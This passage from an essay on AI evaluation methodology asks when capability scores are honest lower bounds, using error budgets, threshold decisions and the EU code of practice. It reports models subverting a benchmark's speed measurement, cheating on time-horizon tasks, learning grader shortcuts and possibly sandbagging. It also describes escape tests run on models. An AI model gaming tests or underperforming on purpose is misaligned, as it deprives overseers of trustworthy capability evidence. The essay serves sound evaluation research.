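| Leaked answers | 0–10 | 0–3 |
| Selection | 3–6 | 0 |
| Largest upward total | 23 | 5 |
| Smallest downward total | 11 | 11 |

If the evaluator also checks the gains from larger token budgets, and the downward ranges are the same on the new tasks, then in the worst case the errors now raise the score by 5 points and lower it by 11. Apart from chance, the score is therefore at least 6 points too low, however the errors are correlated or distributed. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the probability that chance raised the score by more than 6 points is about 4%. This makes "at least 40%" defensible by the usual 95% standard.

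The defensible score is 10 points lower than the original. Some of the drop may be due to chance or slightly harder tasks, but it is close to what we would expect from the first budget. The audit and the new tasks reduced the midpoint of the upward range from 13 points to 2.5.

The margin disappears if the evaluator now runs the test with 40 million tokens. The score will probably rise, but the small token budget no longer counts as a downward error. The remaining downward errors add up to at least 3 points, and the upward ones could still add up to 5, so the total could again be positive or negative. The evaluator would need either to correct the refusals and broken tasks and subtract an allowance for false successes, or to keep "at least 40%" as the claim.

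### The break-even test

Even a careful evaluator may have left an error out of the budget. The break-even test asks how large such an error would have to be to reverse the sign. In the worst case, this is

break-even inflation = smallest downward total − largest upward total

After the audit, the break-even inflation is 11 − 5 = 6 points, which is 12 of the 200 tasks, or 15% of the 80 successes. Apart from chance, the score is too high only if more than 15% of the successes are false for reasons the budget doesn't cover.

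On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, models got credit for crashing the server in 4.8% of attempts, and a similar flaw would not reverse the sign here. Leaked solutions would be a bigger threat. In Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 14 points when it could no longer retrieve known fixes. Leaks of that size in the new tasks would be reason to reject the claim, but anyone who suspects them would have to explain how they happened, since the tasks were unpublished when the model attempted them.

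The test can also show how much a larger token budget must add for the claim to hold. The range for the token budget is an extrapolation, and its lower limit of 8 points makes up most of the minimum downward total. Refusals and broken tasks account for at least 3 points of that total, and the upward errors add up to at most 5, so the larger budget needs to add only 2 points. In the worst case, half a point from each of the four doublings would be enough, although the score would then have no margin for chance. Before the audit, the larger budget would have had to add at least 20 points, the top of its range.

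The break-even inflation of the first budget is −12 points, which means the known errors could reverse the sign even if there were no hidden error. An evaluator could instead use the best estimate, that the score is 6.5 points too low, but would then have to call the score a probable underestimate rather than a lower bound.

### Budgets that cannot settle the sign

The worst-case test needs an upper limit for every upward error. Percentage scores have one automatically, because false successes can't add more points than the model scored. Open-ended scores have no such limit. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests how well agents can speed up the software that runs a language model, and scores them by the speedup. GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that reported 118 million tokens per second, because the agent had subverted the measurement.

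That run also passed an accuracy check meant to stop agents from trading quality for speed. It got 122 of 500 answers right, and the threshold was 121.6. A single result like this can outweigh any plausible amount of under-elicitation in the rest of the test. The evaluator could restore a limit by rejecting speeds that the hardware can't reach, but smaller deceptions would still pass. Time horizons have a similar weakness, as METR found when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success.

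An unknown downward error matters less than an unknown upward one. If the evaluator can't put a minimum on its size, the worst case has to count it as zero. A long list of reasons why a score might be too low therefore doesn't help defend a lower bound until someone has measured at least one of them.

Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. As JCGM points out, an uncertainty estimate can't include an unrecognised systematic effect, but the effect still makes the result wrong. Few evaluators would have thought to list a revealing variable name like the one in OpenAI's protein-binding test. The break-even test allows for such surprises, but only if the evaluator has searched for errors in both directions. If every row in a budget is a reason why the score might be too low, as with the grounds OpenAI gives in its system cards, the sign of the total reflects only which errors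 the evaluator looked for.

An error budget made for one model can also be wrong for the next. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 but many in the GPT-5 family, which had more training on tasks with automatically checked answers. An evaluator who had tested GPT-4o on these puzzles would have set the error from shortcuts to zero, which would have been wrong for GPT-5. They also trained two copies of the same model with different graders, and only the copy trained with the weak grader learned to use shortcuts.

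The evaluator can't fix an old range for cheating by scaling it up for a more capable model, because AISI found no relation in its hacking tests between how capable a model is and how readily it cheats, as CyberScoop also reports. An old range for the token budget is less of a problem. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so the old range will probably understate the downward error, which makes the lower-bound claim harder to defend but no less honest.

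### The objection that the ranges are guesses

Several rows in the example rest on judgement, so the 10% can look more scientific than it is, because it changes with the assumed shape and correlation. This is less of a problem for the worst-case comparison, which uses only the limits.

A developer who calls an uncorrected score a lower bound assumes that the upward errors are no larger than the downward ones, even if they leave out the ranges. The budget makes this assumption explicit, so others can check it row by row.

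Judgement can be as reliable as statistics. JCGM notes that when a laboratory repeats a measurement ten times, the resulting standard deviation is uncertain by about 24%. An experienced reviewer's range for a well-understood error may be just as good, but it has to be based on some evidence. If the evaluator has never looked for cheating, they can't rule out that cheating accounts for the whole score, so the sign of the total error is unknown.

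Evaluators can calculate some errors instead of relying on judgement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes SIREN, a method that corrects for selection when someone tunes prompts on a benchmark. In the tests, its average error stayed within 0.21 percentage points, compared with the 3 to 6 points assumed for selection in the example. PromptEval, a comparison method, was off by at least 0.74 points on average, and on one set of mathematics questions its average error ranged from −4.2 to +6.4 points, depending on the budget and a single setting. A poor correction can therefore add an error whose direction the evaluator doesn't know.

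Written ranges also show people how much a disagreement matters. Suppose a critic of the audited result thinks leaked answers could be worth 10 points instead of 3. The worst case becomes 12 points upward against 11 downward, so the sign of the total is uncertain again. The evaluator can respond by searching for published solutions to the solved tasks. If the critic instead thinks leaks could be worth 5 points, the worst case is 7 points upward against 11 downward. The systematic errors still favour a lower bound, but the margin shrinks from 6 points to 4, and the chance that luck outweighs it rises from about 4% to 12%.

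## Wording the claim and using it in a decision

A bias budget may show that a score is a lower bound, that it is probably too low, or that the direction of its error is unknown. Each of these results needs different wording. The numbers in this table come from the worked audit and the invented hacking test in the last two sections.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model did this at least once, and we verified it." | A reviewer has checked the transcript and the result, and found no leaked answer, grading trick or unreported help |
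| "In this set-up, the model succeeds at least 34% of the time." | The tasks are a fair sample, reviewers have audited the successes, and 34% is a lower limit that allows for chance and for missed cheats |
| "Stronger elicitation would probably raise the score." | The score was still rising when testing stopped, or a better set-up has already raised it on similar tasks |
| "Our best estimate is 56%, and the true rate is probably between 46% and 67%." | The evaluator has an evidence-based range for each known error, in both directions |
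| "We don't know whether this score is too high or too low." | None, but the evaluator should say which errors nobody has measured |

Even if stronger elicitation would probably raise a score, the score may not be a lower bound on the model's capability, because false successes may inflate it by more than better elicitation would add.

Even a careful evaluator can be right to say that it doesn't know whether its result is too high or too low. METR came close to this when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust.

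### Three published claims, reworded

In its framework, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It adds that it includes this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. This supports a charitable reading, in which OpenAI is advising staff not to treat a test result as the most a model can do. That is good advice whether or not the score is inflated. But "rather than a ceiling" is enough to express it, and "lower bound" adds a claim that only an audit can support.

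The version in the system cards could therefore read, "Better elicitation could reveal capabilities we did not see, so these results do not show the most the model can do. Some scores may also be too high, and we say so beside each one." This keeps the warning without suggesting that every score is a minimum. However, OpenAI would have to address upward errors for every test, including tests where it has not looked for any.

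OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts. A statistical lower bound would be, "In this simulated network, Sol succeeds in at least 39% of attempts (95% lower limit, from 7 successes in 10)." This is harder to read and less impressive than the 70% many readers will remember, but it is much less likely to be false. It still depends on the attempts being independent and the successes genuine, which AISI's manual review of transcripts makes plausible.

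AISI also gave Sol ten attempts at Doing Life, a similar network with more security. Sol never finished it, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so summaries of the card should not change "did not solve" to "cannot solve".

The hardest sentence to defend is OpenAI's statement, in the same card, that it tested Sol on widely used, hardened software "to rule out the Critical capability level" in cybersecurity. Sol could not produce a working exploit of critical severity for any of the projects in a standard configuration. OpenAI says the main obstacle was judgement, such as deciding which leads deserved more work. A better scaffold might supply some of that judgement. And if evaluations only "represent a lower bound", as OpenAI writes at the start of the chapter, a failed evaluation can't rule out a capability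 level.

OpenAI could have written, "Sol did not produce such an exploit in our tests. We judge that it is below Critical, assuming that a better set-up would not have made up for its poor choice of leads." A company about to release a model may not like this wording because it is less final than "rule out". But it states the assumption behind the decision, which an outside evaluator could test by trying a better set-up.

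### Floors and ceilings at a threshold

Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can break into 30% of a certain type of network. If the evaluator has shown that the model succeeds at least 34% of the time on such networks, the company should apply the safeguards, and it needs no further argument about elicitation. If the evaluator has shown only that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time, the true rate could be 25% or 60%. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, the company needs an upper bound below 30%.

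False successes can make a lower bound too high, but they only make an upper bound more cautious. Under-elicitation doesn't invalidate a lower bound, but it can make an upper bound much too low. The evaluator should therefore calculate the two bounds separately from the same test. Refusals and suspected cheats count as failures for the lower bound and as successes for the upper bound, which also needs an allowance for better elicitation.

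On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, Astra's raw score of 63% is below the 80% line, but its refusal-adjusted score of 90% is above it, so the test doesn't settle whether Astra had reached the line. OpenAI treated Astra as High "as a precaution", which fits this evidence well because OpenAI didn't have to claim that the model had certainly crossed the threshold.

Floors and ceilings also place opposite demands on the test's difficulty. For a real-world floor, success on the test has to be enough for success at the real task, so the test must be at least as hard as that task. For a ceiling, a model that fails the test must also be unable to do the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) put it in *Declare and Justify*. An easy test is more likely to meet this condition than a hard one. For example, a written virology test can't show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory,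 but a very low score might show that the model lacks knowledge the novice would need. Even then, the model might have another route to the dangerous result that doesn't require that knowledge.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to treat low scores as upper bounds on capability. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it does not have High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. This can be reasonable if OpenAI has set those thresholds well below the dangerous level, but OpenAI doesn't say in the framework how large the margin is. For models that may underperform on purpose, OpenAI suggests using "a conservative upper bound" on their results from tests in which they did not hold back.

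OpenAI's decision to restrict work on its Astra model in August 2026 did not depend on a lower bound. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Later that month, many Astra-related research projects were still on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If OpenAI had waited for a verified lower bound above the Critical threshold, it would have continued that work under weaker security. A company that acts this early will sometimes delay work on a model that turns out to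 be below the threshold.

### The case for an upper bound

Critics of the lower-bound language argue that a lower bound answers the wrong question, which is a stronger objection than imprecision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A company that wants to release a model with light safeguards has to show what the model can't do, and a list of things it can do doesn't show that.

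According to Barnett and Thiergart, the company would have to show that evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm, that their tests are valid stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and that their elicitation is adequate. If the company also wants early warning about future models, it has to assume that some weaker, detectable ability appears before the dangerous one, with a large enough gap for the evaluators to notice and stop.

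Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is people misusing a model, since evaluators only have to match what attackers could find and elicit. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might use methods no human would think of. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

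Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that developers can't currently meet many of that standard's conditions, so applying it strictly would stop a lot of development. People who think the chance of catastrophe is high will see this as the standard working correctly, while those who think it is low will want a rule that allows some uncertainty.

A safety margin is one such rule. The critical commentary suggests adding a buffer to each result, meaning a conservative estimate of what better elicitation, and perhaps better tests, would bring out. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 16 hours, horizons double every four months, and the company tests its best model every four months. By the next test, the horizon may have doubled. If better elicitation could double it again, the company should act once it measures

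16 / (2 × 2) = 4 hours

The weakness of this method is that the second factor of two may be too small. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the 80% time horizon sevenfold. A company that tested with the smaller budget would need a factor of at least seven instead, so it would have to act by the time the measured horizon reached 16 / (2 × 7) hours, or a little over 1 hour. Almost any current model would trigger the safeguards at that threshold. Careful elicitation is therefore worth doing even if the company plans to use a buffer, because it lets the company use a smaller one.

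OpenAI now relies less on capability scores alone. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do. This avoids having to prove that a model is weak, but it still requires an upper bound of another kind. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. If they fail, the evidence has the same limitation as any other failed attempt, since a stronger model or a better set-up might succeed.

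### How late a floor gives warning

A lower bound that lags behind the true level of danger can still be useful if the lag is short. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this lag mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators have tests for each level. The estimate is the highest level at which any test detects the ability. In this setup, tests above the AI's true level never detect the ability, so the estimate can never be too high.

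If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate *k*, then the estimate is on average about 1/*k* below the truth. The chance that the evaluators have not noticed that a model is a distance *d* above the threshold is

e^(−*kd*)

Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and assume AI systems become one unit more dangerous each period. They compare strong tests with tests that have a quarter of the sensitivity. Their results imply that *k* is about 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. When a system is one unit above the threshold, the strong tests miss it 14% of the time and the weak ones 61%. The average delay before the alarm is half a period with the strong tests and one and a half periods with the weak ones.

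The results are much worse if evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous levels. When Bova and colleagues cut the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing that a system had crossed the threshold was about 10% with the strong tests and 40% with the weak ones. When they also moved the threshold above level 6, the chance exceeded 80% with either set of tests, so good tests below the threshold did not make up for the lack of tests above it.

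These numbers are only illustrations, and Bova and colleagues say real detection rates are hard to estimate, but the reasoning applies to real evaluations. A company that wants timely warning from a lower bound needs tests that are harder than the threshold requires. ExploitBench can't provide that warning for models stronger than Astra, because Astra already scores 100%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between harder tests and tests close to the current best models' abilities, because the latter show how fast danger is rising.

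Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the errors that make scores too high, and they suggest allowing for false positives in future work. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so one false success at a high level is enough to make it wrong. If evaluators run ten tests that are beyond an AI model's ability, and each has a 2% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 18%. In most of the simulations the estimate also never falls, so the mistake would remain until someone checked it.

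Audits can also be misused. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the obstacles to good testing, because a company under a tight deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive and spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. An evaluator can make this harder by writing down, before the test, what will count as a false success. Until someone has checked a suspicious success near a threshold, the company should leave it out of the floor but count it in the ceiling, and keep any precautions required at that ceiling.

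### Whether the phrase is honest

A lower bound can be true but uninformative, as zero is for every success rate. If errors that inflate the measured rate are small, the claim "this is a lower bound" becomes more likely to be true as testing gets worse. A company that spends one afternoon on poor prompts and reports "at least 10%" has probably told the truth, but it has learned very little, and the phrase makes its weak testing sound like caution. To judge whether the model is dangerous, a reader needs to know how far above 10% the real rate might be.

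The phrase can also make an inflated score sound cautious. When a company says "at least 60%", readers may assume it is understating the result and not ask whether some of the 60% came from leaked answers. They are then likely to overestimate the model's ability, whereas with weak testing they are likely to overestimate how good the test was.

OpenAI's general disclaimer is honest, since the reasons it gives are true and it warns against a dangerous mistake. But the same disclaimer is misleading when it covers the ExploitBench score, which OpenAI itself suspects is too high, even if nobody meant it to be. Reporting two numbers beside each score would mostly prevent both the mistake and the misleading disclaimer: the share of audited successes that were false, and how much the score rose the last time the evaluator strengthened the elicitation.

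### What the EU's code asks for

The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter, which covers evaluations, applies only to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later, including by requesting information and recalling models.

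According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires companies that sign the code to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential attackers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include changing the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

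This helps specify the target quantity, because an evaluator must say who the attacker is before trying to match the attacker's abilities. It also makes weak testing harder to excuse. But a company could meet all of these elicitation requirements and still report an inflated score, since better prompts and larger budgets don't remove leaked answers or fix a faulty grader.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies will often need the best methods available, but the chapter also allows a simpler method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. To use this exception, a company needs an upper bound on the model's abilities. A low score on a simple test doesn't provide one, because the test may have missed abilities that a better one would reveal. The company would need a reason to think that even strong elicitation could not bring the model near a dangerous level, such as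 the model's failure on much easier tasks under generous conditions.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge a lower-bound claim can begin with these questions.

- Which model, set-up, tasks and number of attempts does the number refer to?
- Is the number the score itself, or a lower limit that allows for chance?
- How many successes did reviewers read, how did they choose them, and how many were false?
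- How many planted cheats did the reviewers miss?
- Did the evaluator pick the best of several set-ups, and if so, did they test it again on new tasks?
- How did the evaluator count refusals, crashes and suspected cheats, and what would the score be if they had counted them the other way?
- Was the score still rising when testing stopped?
- Does the decision need a floor or a ceiling? If it needs a ceiling, how large is the safety margin, and what is the evidence for its size?
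- When will the company test again, and what result would change its decision?

If a company can't answer the questions about false successes, a reviewer should read "at least 60%" as "the test recorded 60%, and we don't know whether that is too high or too low".
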